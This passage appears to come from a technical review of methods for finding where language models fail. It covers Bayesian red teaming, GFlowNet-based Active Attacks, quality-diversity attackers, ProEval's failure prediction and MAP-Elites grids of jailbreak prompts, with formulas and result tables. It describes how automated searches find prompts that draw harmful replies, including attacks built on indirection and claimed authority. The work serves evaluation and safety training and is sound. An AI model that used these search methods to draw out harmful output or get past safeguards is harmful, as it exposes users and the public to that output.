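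Language models also take a different kind of input. Every point in an ACAS Xu polytope describes a possible encounter between two aircraft. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. One could in principle compute polytopes in the space of these numbers, but almost none of their points would correspond to any text. Listing every prompt is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

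Exact methods also need a definition of failure in terms of the network's output numbers. For property 2, four comparisons are enough. For the medicine chatbot, a tester could require "No" to score higher than "Yes" as the first word of a reply about an overdose, but the chatbot could approve the dose in many other ways. A judge network attached to the chatbot would provide a formal score, but the calculation would then have to cover both networks. The region would contain every input whose reply the judge scores as a failure, including those it scores wrongly.

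Even for ACAS Xu, the formal definition was only a rough guide to danger. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

Of these methods, ε-ProVe is the easiest to apply to a language model, because it only has to run the network, not analyse its weights. If the same question always got the same score, a tester could use it to divide the chatbot's map of ages and doses into boxes. But the 2,462 safe boxes for N2,1 alone required more than 8.6 million runs. At one second per reply, a chatbot would take about 100 days to answer that many queries, plus the time to judge the replies.

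## Bayesian red teaming: a surrogate that finds many different failures

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The simplest automated version runs the model on a large collection of prompts and keeps those that get bad replies, which wastes most of the queries if failures are rare. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a Gaussian process to choose the prompts, an early use of such a surrogate on language models. The models it tested are now old. Its main results are for a small chatbot, BlenderBot-3B, and its most capable targets were two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. The method needs only prompts, replies and scores, so a tester could apply it to a current model.

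### From a pool of prompts to the next test

Each search starts with a fixed pool of candidate prompts. Some pools came from published collections of conversations, and a language model wrote others by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. The largest had a million questions. A classifier scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure. A pretrained network turns each prompt into an embedding, and the Gaussian process predicts the score from that embedding. Its kernel has a separate length scale for each number in the embedding, so it can learn which numbers matter for predicting harm.

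After 50 random tests, the program switches to a query rule from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate to look for the highest value of a function that is expensive to evaluate. The rule is called expected improvement. If b is the best score so far, it picks the input with the largest average gain over b, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − b, 0)].

Used unchanged, this rule would chase a single record score. Lee and colleagues wanted many different failures, so they replaced f(x) with

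f(x) − w·S(x),

where S(x) measures how much the wording of x and the failures found so far overlap, and w is the weight of this penalty. The measure is Self-BLEU, which compares each text with the others and counts the words and word pairs they share. A lower value means more varied texts. The program can calculate the penalty before running the target model, so only f needs a surrogate. It raises w by 1% whenever the failures found so far are too alike, and lowers it again when they are more varied than the user asked for.

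They also changed b, the best result so far, by counting every score above 0 as 0 when calculating it. Suppose the worst reply yet scored 0.9, and an untested prompt has a predicted score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the ordinary rule, this prompt's expected improvement is close to 0 because it is unlikely to beat 0.9. With the cap, and ignoring the penalty, its expected improvement is 0.6.

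A second version of the method replaces up to three words in each prompt. A language model suggests up to 40 replacements for a word, all of the same part of speech. One Gaussian process predicts the highest score each prompt in the pool could reach after editing, and another predicts the scores of the edited versions. A prompt of 15 words has about 29 million versions with exactly three replacements. The program makes one replacement at a time and keeps the best, so it needs at most 1,800 predictions for such a prompt, and it runs the target model only on the final version.

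### Keeping the computation affordable

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. With 20,000 tests, fitting the surrogate would take far longer than running the chatbot. Lee and colleagues therefore fit it to at most 1,000 earlier tests, which makes fitting up to 8,000 times faster. They pick the first test at random, then keep adding the one least similar to those already chosen, so that the 1,000 are spread over everything tested so far.

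The program also picks prompts in batches of ten. It takes the 200 with the highest expected improvement, starts the batch with the best, and adds the others one by one to maximise the determinant of the batch's posterior covariance matrix. For two prompts with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the determinant is 1 − r², or 0.19 when r is 0.9 and 0.99 when r is 0.1. This keeps near-duplicates out of the batch. On a pool of 116,000 prompts, a run of 20,000 queries took 3 hours on one graphics processor, or 13 hours with editing.

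### How many failures it found

The experiments covered chatbots, a model that continues a given text, and an image generator. The failure counts below are calculated from the reported success rates.

| Target model | Classifier | Queries | Random choice | Bayesian, from the pool | Bayesian, with edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot-3B, generated questions | Offensive dialogue | 20,000 | 160 | 2,060 | 7,820 |
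| A GPT-3.5 chatbot with a friendly persona | Offensive dialogue | 5,000 | 535 | 2,020 | 3,210 |
| GPT-3, continuing a text | Toxicity | 10,000 | 3,410 | 5,060 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion, generating images | Image safety filter | 5,000 | 277 | 1,380 | 3,567 |

For BlenderBot-3B and the pool of a million questions, the study also compared several stronger baselines.

| Method | Failures in 20,000 queries | Self-BLEU |
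| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 160 | 51.6 |
| The prompts that are most offensive in themselves | 1,560 | 51.9 |
| Language model shown five high-scoring prompts | 1,480 | 49.6 |
| Language model fine-tuned on successful prompts | 2,400 | 58.9 |
| Bayesian, from the pool | 2,060 | 50.8 |
| Bayesian, with edits | 7,820 | 48.6 |

The two baselines that generate new prompts had an advantage the table doesn't show. They first used the target's replies to the whole pool, which takes another million queries. The baseline in the second row, which sorts prompts by their own offensiveness, needs no surrogate, yet it found three quarters as many failures as the Bayesian search of the pool. When Lee and colleagues gave the surrogate these offensiveness scores as an extra input, the search found 2,480 failures. On a pool of 116,000 conversational prompts, however, sorting and the search with the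 improved surrogate each found about 960 failures.

The version with edits did far better, but none of the baselines edits prompts, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the surrogate and how much from having many more prompts to choose from. A harder test used the pool of a million prompts with all the offensive ones removed, so that only innocent-looking questions could count. The version with edits and offensiveness scores still found about 3,120 failures, compared with 1,080 for the best baseline.

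A search that maximises a classifier's score may also find the classifier's mistakes. Lee and colleagues had three raters check each of 500 random tests from the version with edits. The classifier had flagged 224 of these exchanges as offensive, and most raters agreed on only 131 (58%). The share was even lower for the two generating baselines (38% and 28%), so the Bayesian search doesn't seem to exploit the classifier more than they do. The raters also found 55 offensive exchanges among the 276 that the classifier had passed. Because the classifier often errs in both directions, even a complete search would find the failures as the classifier defines them, which differ from the failures people care about.

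### Ten failures and no edges

Expected improvement favours high scores, whereas level-set estimation needs tests near the threshold. The four questions about medicines from the discussion of the straddle rule show the difference. Question A, with a predicted score of 0.80, was almost certainly a failure, while B, at 0.45, could have been on either side of the 0.5 threshold. With equal penalties and the threshold as the score to beat, the expected improvement is 0.30 for A, 0.06 for B and about 0.01 for C and D, so Bayesian red teaming tests A, which the straddle rule ranked last.

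A red teamer who wants examples of bad replies is right to prefer A, but someone mapping the whole failure region would test B, because a result there can change the map. Huang and colleagues, whose ProEval method targets the whole failure region, also class Bayesian red teaming as optimisation, with a heuristic penalty to force diversity.

Suppose the medicine chatbot's replies depend only on the dose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot fails between 20 and 40 and between 70 and 90, and the harm score peaks at 30 and 80. Two testers each start with safe results at 5, 55 and 98 and failures at 30 and 80, and each has eight more tests.

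The first tester looks for high scores and tests 28, 29, 31, 32, 78, 79, 81 and 82. All eight fail, which brings the total to ten failures across both parts of the region. But the lower edge of the first interval could be anywhere between 5 and 28, and the other three edges are almost as uncertain. Even if we assume only two intervals, their total length could be anything from 8 to 93.

The second tester halves the gap around each edge twice. It finds only six failures, fewer than the first tester, but locates the failing regions much more precisely. The edges now lie between 17.5 and 23.75, 36.25 and 42.5, 67.5 and 73.75, and 89 and 93.5, so the total length is between 27.75 and 51 (the true value is 40).

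A penalty on similar wording wouldn't help the first tester. To locate an edge, one needs two nearly identical inputs, one that fails and one that passes. The penalty discourages tests close to known failures, and fitting the surrogate to the 1,000 most spread-out tests tends to discard such pairs. One could still draw a map from the fitted surrogate by listing every prompt in the pool that it predicts will fail. Lee and colleagues don't report how accurate such a map would be, and I expect it would be poor near the threshold, because the search isn't designed to concentrate tests there.

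The size of the region can't be estimated from the search's success rate either, but it can be estimated within the pool by testing randomly chosen inputs. Random choice found failures in 0.8% of its tests on the million questions, which implies about 8,000 failing questions. The Bayesian search of the same pool found 2,060, so it missed about three quarters of them. In a pool of 63,000 prompts from conversations about emotions, the same calculation gives about 1,760 failing prompts, and the search found 1,400, or about 80%. The search's success rate was 10.3% in the first pool and 7.0% in the second, so a tester who saw only those rates would probably have guessed that the first search was more complete.

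### Attackers trained for coverage

Much of the later work trains a language model to write the attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, trains an attacker through self-play against models of the GPT-5 generation and evaluates it mainly by its success rates. Training for success alone can narrow the search. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava rewarded an attacker only for succeeding, and its attacks became less varied while its success rate kept rising. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in evolutionary searches, where a single harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same effective family of attacks.

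Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, deal with this by changing the target model during the search. They start from an existing method, GFlowNets, that trains an attacker to write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model, r(x) is the average probability that a classifier calls the reply harmful, and β is 0.1. In principle, this should yield many kinds of successful prompts. In practice the attacker settles on those that are easy to find. After every 1,000 training steps, Yun and colleagues therefore fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restart the attacker from scratch. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find others. This added 78 minutes to a training run of 22.5 hours.

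The resulting prompts covered 6 of the classifier's 11 categories of harm, while the examples from each earlier method fell into a single category. After safety training on the prompts from plain GFlowNets, a target model still gave harmful replies to 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks. After safety training on the prompts from Active Attacks, a target model gave harmful replies to 0.07% of the prompts from plain GFlowNets.

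Yun and colleagues also found that the distance between embeddings, the usual measure of diversity, can be misleading. GFlowNets scored fairly well on it even though nearly all their prompts were about finding out where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues instead measure, in effect, the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. Self-BLEU has the same weakness, since a search can lower it by rephrasing one kind of request.

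Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, measure coverage on a grid of 14 categories of harm by 11 styles of attack. They train four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles, and reward a prompt for matching the requested category and style as well as for getting a harmful reply. On three small target models, their method filled 96% to 98% of the 154 cells, compared with 74% to 80% for GFlowNets.

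A cell counts as filled once it holds any prompt, even one with a low harm score. Based on the reported totals, the best prompt in a filled cell scored about 0.86 on average for one target and 0.62 for another, so some filled cells may contain no failure. We also can't tell from a single successful role-play prompt about fraud whether one in a thousand such prompts would succeed or nearly all of them.

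Neither method estimates a failure region. They give no probability of failure for untested prompts, and their rewards steer the search away from the threshold. In the formula above, a prompt with r = 0.5 gets about 1/150 the weight of an equally natural one with r = 1. Active Attacks also collects its failures from a changing target model, although on average 89% of its prompts made the original models fail.

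For safety training, a varied collection of failures may be enough. Target models trained on prompts from Active Attacks resisted 99.7% of the attacks from six methods, compared with 91.0% for those trained on prompts from GFlowNets. But Active Attacks was one of the six methods, and all six used small attackers that wrote prompts of at most 20 tokens, so these figures don't show how the trained models would respond to longer or quite different prompts.

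## ProEval: predicting where a language model fails from the failures of others

The surrogate in Bayesian red teaming starts each search with no information about the target model. But developers often have the results of older models on the same questions, and a question that most of those models failed will probably be hard for the next one too. ProEval, which Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2026, builds its surrogate from such results.

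ProEval also tries to draw varied inputs from the whole failure region, whereas Bayesian red teaming looks for high scores. Huang and colleagues call ProEval's approach superlevel-set sampling. The idea comes from robotics. In *Active model learning and diverse action sampling for task and motion planning* (Wang, Garrett and colleagues, 2018), a simulated robot learned to pour from one cup into another. Each movement's score was the share of the liquid that reached the second cup, minus a required minimum. The robot first used the straddle rule to find the edge of the region of successful movements. A planner then drew varied movements from the part of the region where even μ(x) − βσ(x) was above the threshold, so that each was very likely to work. ProEval has no separate stage for finding the edge.

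### A prior made of other models' scores

In ProEval's experiments, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. Suppose four older chatbots have answered four questions about medicines, and a new chatbot then fails question P.

| Question | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 3 | Chatbot 4 | Mean | Prediction after the new chatbot fails P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 (tested) |
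| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean column is the prior mean m(x). The kernel is the covariance of the scores across the N past models,

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − m(x)) (yᵢ(x′) − m(x′)) / (N − 1),

where yᵢ(x) is the score of model i on question x. Here k(P, P) is 0.33, k(P, Q) is 0.17 and k(P, R) is −0.33. The failure on P is 0.5 above the first guess. Ignoring noise, the usual Gaussian process formula raises the prediction for Q by (0.17/0.33) × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers the one for R by 0.5. The program never looks at the wording. P and Q could be about quite different medicines, as long as the same chatbots tend to fail on both.

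Question S shows a serious limitation. No past chatbot failed it, so its variance is zero, and no result can change its prediction, not even a test of S itself. If the new chatbot is the first to fail S, the surrogate will miss that failure. The prediction for any new model is the mean plus a weighted mixture of the past models' deviations from it, so with 15 past models the surrogate can vary in only 14 independent ways, however many questions there are.

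The method therefore needs models to fail on the same questions. Huang and colleagues found positive correlations between the scores of every pair of models on two benchmarks, StrategyQA and SVAMP. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence from 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, which suggests that transfer between strong models may get easier.

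The covariance prior works only for questions that all the past models have answered. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) can predict benchmark scores even when different models have answered different questions. ProEval's alternative is to use a kernel over text embeddings, so that a failure on one question raises the predicted chance of failure on questions with similar meanings. The "raw" version uses the embeddings unchanged, while the "tuned" version first passes them through a small neural network trained to make the past models' scores as probable as possible under the Gaussian process. All the failure searches below used embeddings. Huang and colleagues tested the covariance prior only for estimating average performance.

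### Which past models to trust

A target model that is unlike the past ones can make the prior harmful. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, study this effect, in which data from a poorly related source lowers performance on the target task, and propose filtering out unrelated data. ProEval filters whole models:

1. It takes each model's scores on every benchmark except the one under test, and compresses them into a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models.
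2. It fits a mixture of bell curves to these numbers, which groups models that make similar errors.
3. It builds the prior only from past models in the target's group.
4. If there are fewer than three of them, it abstains and gives no estimate.

The choice of past models can greatly affect the error. When Huang and colleagues built priors from pairs of models for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best. The covariance prior can also do worse than random sampling. With about 13 queries on GSM8K, its estimate of the average failure rate of Gemma 3 12B, a small model, was off by 29.8 percentage points, while a random sample of the same size was off by 6.3. The same happened with the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash on DICES, a set of safety ratings, where the error was 18.4 points with the prior and 6.0 with random sampling.

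Abstaining seems to help more than grouping does. In 78 trials on six benchmarks, grouping with abstention had a median error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 when the prior used all the other models. The mean errors were nearly equal (2.74 and 2.77), even though grouping with abstention skipped 17 trials. Grouping without abstention had a mean error of 3.94, which implies an average of about 8 points on those 17 trials. A developer who needs an answer every time could use all the other models, which is simpler and about as accurate as grouping with abstention.

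Grouping is also impossible for a model with no results on other benchmarks, so ProEval uses every past model in that case. Predictions tend to be least reliable in this situation. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found that predictions were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used for training. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models using only models released before them. Knowing ten of a new model's scores instead of one cut the median error by about 72%, and a few results from the new model helped more than adding past models.

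### Uncertain, but plausibly a failure

To choose a question from a fixed pool, ProEval rates each one by

α(x) = σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise.

Of the questions that meet the condition, the rule picks the one with the greatest variance. Here are its ratings, with λ = 0.5, for questions A, B and C from the discussion of the straddle rule.

| Question | μ | σ | Rating, β = 0 | Rating, β = 1 | Rating, β = 2 |
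| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

With β = 0, only A is eligible. With β = 1, B is also eligible (0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65) and ranks above A because it is more uncertain. C has only a 9% chance of being a failure, but it becomes eligible once β reaches 1.33 and then ranks above both A and B. A tester who raises β to avoid overlooking failures therefore uses more queries on questions that are probably safe.

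With β = 1, the rule agrees with the straddle rule except on inputs clearly above the threshold. The straddle rule penalises these inputs, while ProEval does not use the predicted score of a question once it is eligible. ProEval therefore spreads its tests over the whole probable failure region, so fewer of them help to locate the region's edge.

### Writing new questions

ProEval can also generate questions that aren't in the existing pool. It gives a language model a few of the pool's highest-rated questions, tells it that AI models failed on them, and prompts it to write a new question with the same reasoning pattern. The generator must also solve its question step by step, and its solution becomes the answer key for judging the target's reply.

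New questions tend to copy the subject of the examples, so that examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. In a topic-guided version, software sorts the pool into topics and a bandit algorithm chooses among them. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. ProEval uses an algorithm called UCB1, whose standard form picks the topic with the highest value of

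r + √(2 ln t / n),

where r is the share of questions on that topic that have produced failures, n is the number tried on it, and t is the total so far. After 20 questions, a topic with five failures in ten tries scores 0.50 + 0.77 = 1.27. One with no failures in two tries scores 0 + 1.73, so it goes next, because two tries are too few to dismiss it. The generator then transfers the reasoning pattern of the examples to the chosen topic, even if the examples were about something else.

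### Failures found in Gemini 2.5 Flash

The main experiments allowed each method 100 queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged the results of ten runs. They covered math problems like those in GSM8K and yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, like those in StrategyQA. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. The diversity score combines the spread of the embeddings with the balance between topics, and a higher score means more variety.

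| Method | StrategyQA failures | StrategyQA diversity | GSM8K failures | GSM8K diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, ProEval, raw embeddings | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Pool, ProEval, tuned embeddings | 46.0% | 0.51 | 28.0% | 0.58 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
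| New questions, ProEval examples, raw | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| New questions, ProEval examples, tuned | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.72 |
| New questions, ProEval examples and topics, raw | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |
| New questions, ProEval examples and topics, tuned | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.73 |

When selecting questions from the pool, ProEval found nearly three times as many failures as random choice on StrategyQA and more than four times as many on GSM8K. However, the questions it chose were less varied, even though its query rule favours unexplored areas.

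For new questions, the most informative comparison is with random examples, because it isolates the effect of choosing the examples. Using ProEval's examples instead of random ones raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on StrategyQA and from 6.3% to 27.7% on GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K increase may come from the instructions, because only the guided version included an instruction to mimic the examples' reasoning.

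Some results are less favourable. On StrategyQA, topic guidance with raw embeddings found fewer failures (26.0%) than a generator with no guidance (30.3%). The unguided figure may be partly a fluke, because weaker targets failed less often on unguided questions from the same generator (20.5% for Gemma 3 27B and 15.2% for Qwen3 32B). If so, topic guidance did better than it appears. Tuning the embeddings on past models' scores lowered the failure rate in five of the six comparisons in the table. The study also lacks a simple but important baseline, which would use no surrogate and just test the pool questions that most past models failed.

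GPT-5 was the strongest model targeted in the failure searches. Huang and colleagues tried three guided versions of the search on it and found failures in 15.4% to 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation. On mathematics, the guided versions found failures in 15.3% to 20.5% of questions, compared with 3.2%. Guided search also helps on a stronger model, although GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

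### Wrong answers in the key

The generator's mistakes can create false failures. To check how often this happens, four of the researchers solved 80 of the generated questions. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly. On the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer five times, a different wrong answer twice, and the right answer with faulty reasoning once. The scoring therefore missed five real failures and counted one correct answer as a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that their reported failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

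The check supports this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but eight cases are too few to establish a bound for other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understates that of stronger ones. Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably records too few failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from the same company. GPT-5 comes from a different company and is closer to Gemini 3 Pro in strength. If a tenth of the answer keys were wrong and GPT-5 answered all those questions correctly, about half of its recorded failures would be false.

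Using the same generator for every method doesn't remove the problem either. Guided questions are meant to be harder, so their answer keys may be wrong more often, which would exaggerate the benefit of guidance.

Some questions have no correct answer. The paper gives five mathematics problems as examples of failures that its guided search found, and three of them are defective. In one, a boy is 25½ according to one statement and 13⅓ according to another. Another implies that a quiz contestant gave 11.25 correct answers. A third, about a rug, doesn't specify the size of its square panels. The five problems aren't a random sample, but these defects suggest that the search may be partly finding bad questions.

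Faulty questions in the pool could be one source of the trouble. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of mislabelled or badly written questions in GSM8K exceeded the reported error rate of leading models. A question that strong models all "fail" may well have a wrong answer key, and ProEval would give the generator such questions as examples. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors from GSM8K have already spread to later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants.

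Past models' scores can also help find the bad questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used unusual patterns of answers across models to flag questions for experts to review, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were defective. A tester could run such a check on the pool before giving ProEval any examples.

### A good average from a poor map

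ProEval also estimates a model's average failure rate by averaging the surrogate's predictions over all the questions. It picks the tests that most reduce the uncertainty of that average. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the baselines to come within one percentage point of the true rate. On StrategyQA, 16 queries with the covariance prior gave an error of 1.1 points, compared with 6.2 for a plain random sample. Picking the 16 questions at random but keeping the prior gave 1.5, so most of that improvement came from the prior.

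A surrogate can estimate a model's average failure rate accurately without identifying which inputs the model fails on. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 questions. A surrogate that predicts 0.1 for every question gets the average exactly right, but with β = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, its estimated failure region is empty.

Conversely, a surrogate can rank questions well enough to find failures without giving the accurate probabilities that a map needs. Raw embeddings found the most failures on StrategyQA, but in the tests with 16 queries their estimate of the average failure rate was off by 12.8 points, twice the error of random sampling.

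One reason to doubt them is that ProEval treats pass/fail scores as if they followed a bell curve. A question with a 1% chance of being a failure has a score with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a bell curve with those values has only about 4 ten-millionths of its area above 0.5. The surrogate would practically rule out a failure that should occur in one of every hundred such questions. For a 30% chance, the curve gives 33%, so the distortion mainly affects rare failures, which matter most in a fairly safe model. Huang and colleagues kept the bell curve because it gives exact formulas for the average. They also tried a Gaussian process made for pass/fail data, but it often estimated the average less accurately.

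The paper's theorem doesn't show that the map is reliable either, since it bounds the extra error in the average that comes from learning the prior instead of knowing it. The bound exists only if the number of past models exceeds the number of queries by more than two, and the StrategyQA test had at most 15 past models for 16 queries. Huang and colleagues say the number of past models has to grow faster than the number of test questions for the bound to be informative. They suggest that a developer could count the many versions saved during training as past models. But for StrategyQA's 1,603 questions, at 95% confidence and with a score variance of 0.25, the formula requires over two million past models before the bound falls below 1, the largest error possible. Saved versions of one model are also too similar to count as independent draws.

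### How to test the map

ProEval reports the number and diversity of the failures found in its discovery experiments, but not the share of the failure region they cover. That share can be roughly estimated if the pools were the full question sets, with 1,603 questions for StrategyQA and 1,319 for GSM8K. The failure rates when questions were chosen at random then imply about 277 and 92 failing questions, of which ProEval found 48 (17%) and 30 (33%). With only 100 queries, it could have found at most 36% of the StrategyQA failures directly, so identifying more would require using the surrogate's predictions for untested questions.

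Huang and colleagues could check those predictions without running the target, since they already have its scores on every benchmark question. After 100 queries, they could have the surrogate label all the untested questions, then use the stored scores to count the failures it missed and the false alarms it raised at each value of β. They could also check whether about 30% of the questions with a predicted failure probability of 30% fail. The same surrogate with 100 randomly chosen tests would make a good comparison, as would a rule that flags every question most past models failed. They would first have to remove the defective questions, because otherwise flagging one could count as finding a real failure.

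Parashar and colleagues ran a similar check on an artificial problem with two inputs. They compared a Gaussian process's reconstruction of the failure regions with the true ones, and their method found both regions within 40 samples. *PredictaBoard* (2025) also checks predictions, measuring how well a predictor forecasts a language model's success on individual questions, including questions unlike those used to train the predictor.

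ProEval would need a separate test for harmful behaviour. Its ICML conference summary mentions finding up to five times more hidden flaws and safety issues, but both discovery tasks were about reasoning. The safety datasets were used only to estimate averages, and on them the models rated content as people would rather than answering dangerous requests. There is also no complete list of failures on generated questions to compare the results with. To test the surrogate's predictions, people who haven't seen the search results could write several hundred new questions on the mapped topics, and the surrogate could predict which ones the target model would fail before it answered.

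## Maps over chosen features of a prompt

ProEval's embeddings don't help a developer understand what the failing questions have in common, because no single number in an embedding has a plain meaning. The medicine chatbot's map is easier to read because its axes are the child's age and the dose. Testers can make equally readable maps for free text by choosing a few features that people can describe and recording how badly the model behaves for each combination. These maps omit anything the chosen features don't capture.

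Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, explored such a map with reinforcement learning. For three image classifiers, the features were rotation, darkness and colour saturation, with 125 combinations. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they were an attribute, a profession and a place that filled the gaps in a prompt template, with 27 combinations. A neural network called a deep Q-network learned by trial and error which combinations gave the most reward, which was designed to be higher where failure was more likely. In one mode, the program jumped between distant combinations to find areas where failure was likely. In another, it took small steps from a chosen starting point and lost reward for each step, which encouraged it to find the smallest change that made the model fail.

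The network found 109 failures in EfficientNetV2, the most accurate of the classifiers, while the best of five simple search rules found 22. For Stable Diffusion, the figures were 85 and 31. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the simple rules adapted their choice of image or prompt, whereas the network learned which changes to make to the image or prompt.

Sagar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the combinations that failed most. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a balanced set of pictures of men and women lowered its ratio of male to female images from 1.65 to 1.16, but the peak of the failure map moved from artists in research centres to scientists in corporate offices. Fine-tuning BART, a model that summarises text, changed the most damaging edit to a text from deleting a random word to repeating one. Users are meant to repeat the cycle until the only failures left are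 ones they consider unimportant.

Sagar and colleagues treat combinations that the search never visited as uncertain rather than safe, which is good practice. Their map is still not an estimate of the failure region, because it rescales the predicted rewards for each input so that they add up to 1 over all combinations. A model that fails everywhere and one that fails nowhere could therefore produce the same map. (They also tried ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which tended to get stuck in one area, but with query rules that look for extreme values rather than edges.)

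### A grid of 625 cells

For *Manifold of Failure*, the 2026 study that found such different patterns in three language models, Munshi and colleagues chose two features of a prompt: how indirectly it asks for something harmful and how strongly it claims authority or permission. They divided each feature into 25 intervals, giving a grid of 625 cells. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the replies from 0 to 1 across ten categories of harm, and any score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

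The search used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described for problems such as designing robots. For prompts, it works like this:

1. Run the target model on some starting prompts and put each prompt in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its prompt.
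3. Run the target model on the copy, score the reply, and work out which cell the copy belongs in. It may not be the cell of the original.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower score. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

If a cell holds a prompt that scored 0.4, a new one that scores 0.6 replaces it, and a later one that scores 0.55 is discarded. Each new prompt is compared only with the one in its own cell, so a mild failure in an unusual cell survives even if other cells hold much worse ones. This prevents the search from settling on a single kind of attack, as attackers trained only for success tend to do. Keeping these milder failures also helps the search find new ones. In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, most solutions had parents nearby on the map, but their full lineages often passed through several distant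 regions.

*DeepHyperion* (2021) had already used the same kind of search to map the failures of neural networks. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the map's axes could be how bold and how broken the strokes are.

Munshi and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random prompts and three established attack methods, allowing 15,000 queries per model. GCG uses the target model's weights, PAIR refines a prompt over repeated attempts, and TAP searches a tree of variations. The cell counts below are calculated from the reported coverage.

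| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled | Failing | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | Failing | GPT-5-Mini: filled | Failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 31 | 0 |
| GCG | 45 | 173 | 217 | 0 | not run | not run |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 | 188 | 0 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 | 366 | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 | 452 | 0 |

MAP-Elites covered 63% of the grid for Llama-3-8B, 36% for GPT-OSS-20B and 72% for GPT-5-Mini. It found the most failing cells in both models that had any, although PAIR filled far more of the grid for GPT-OSS-20B. GCG is listed as filling only 45 cells for Llama-3-8B but finding 173 failing ones, so one of those figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

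### The worst prompt and the typical prompt

Each cell keeps only the worst prompt found there, so a failing cell shows that at least one prompt with those features got a harmful reply. That prompt could be the only one of dozens that did. Munshi and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B as almost universally vulnerable because 94% of its filled cells fail, but that percentage doesn't measure the share of prompts that fail.

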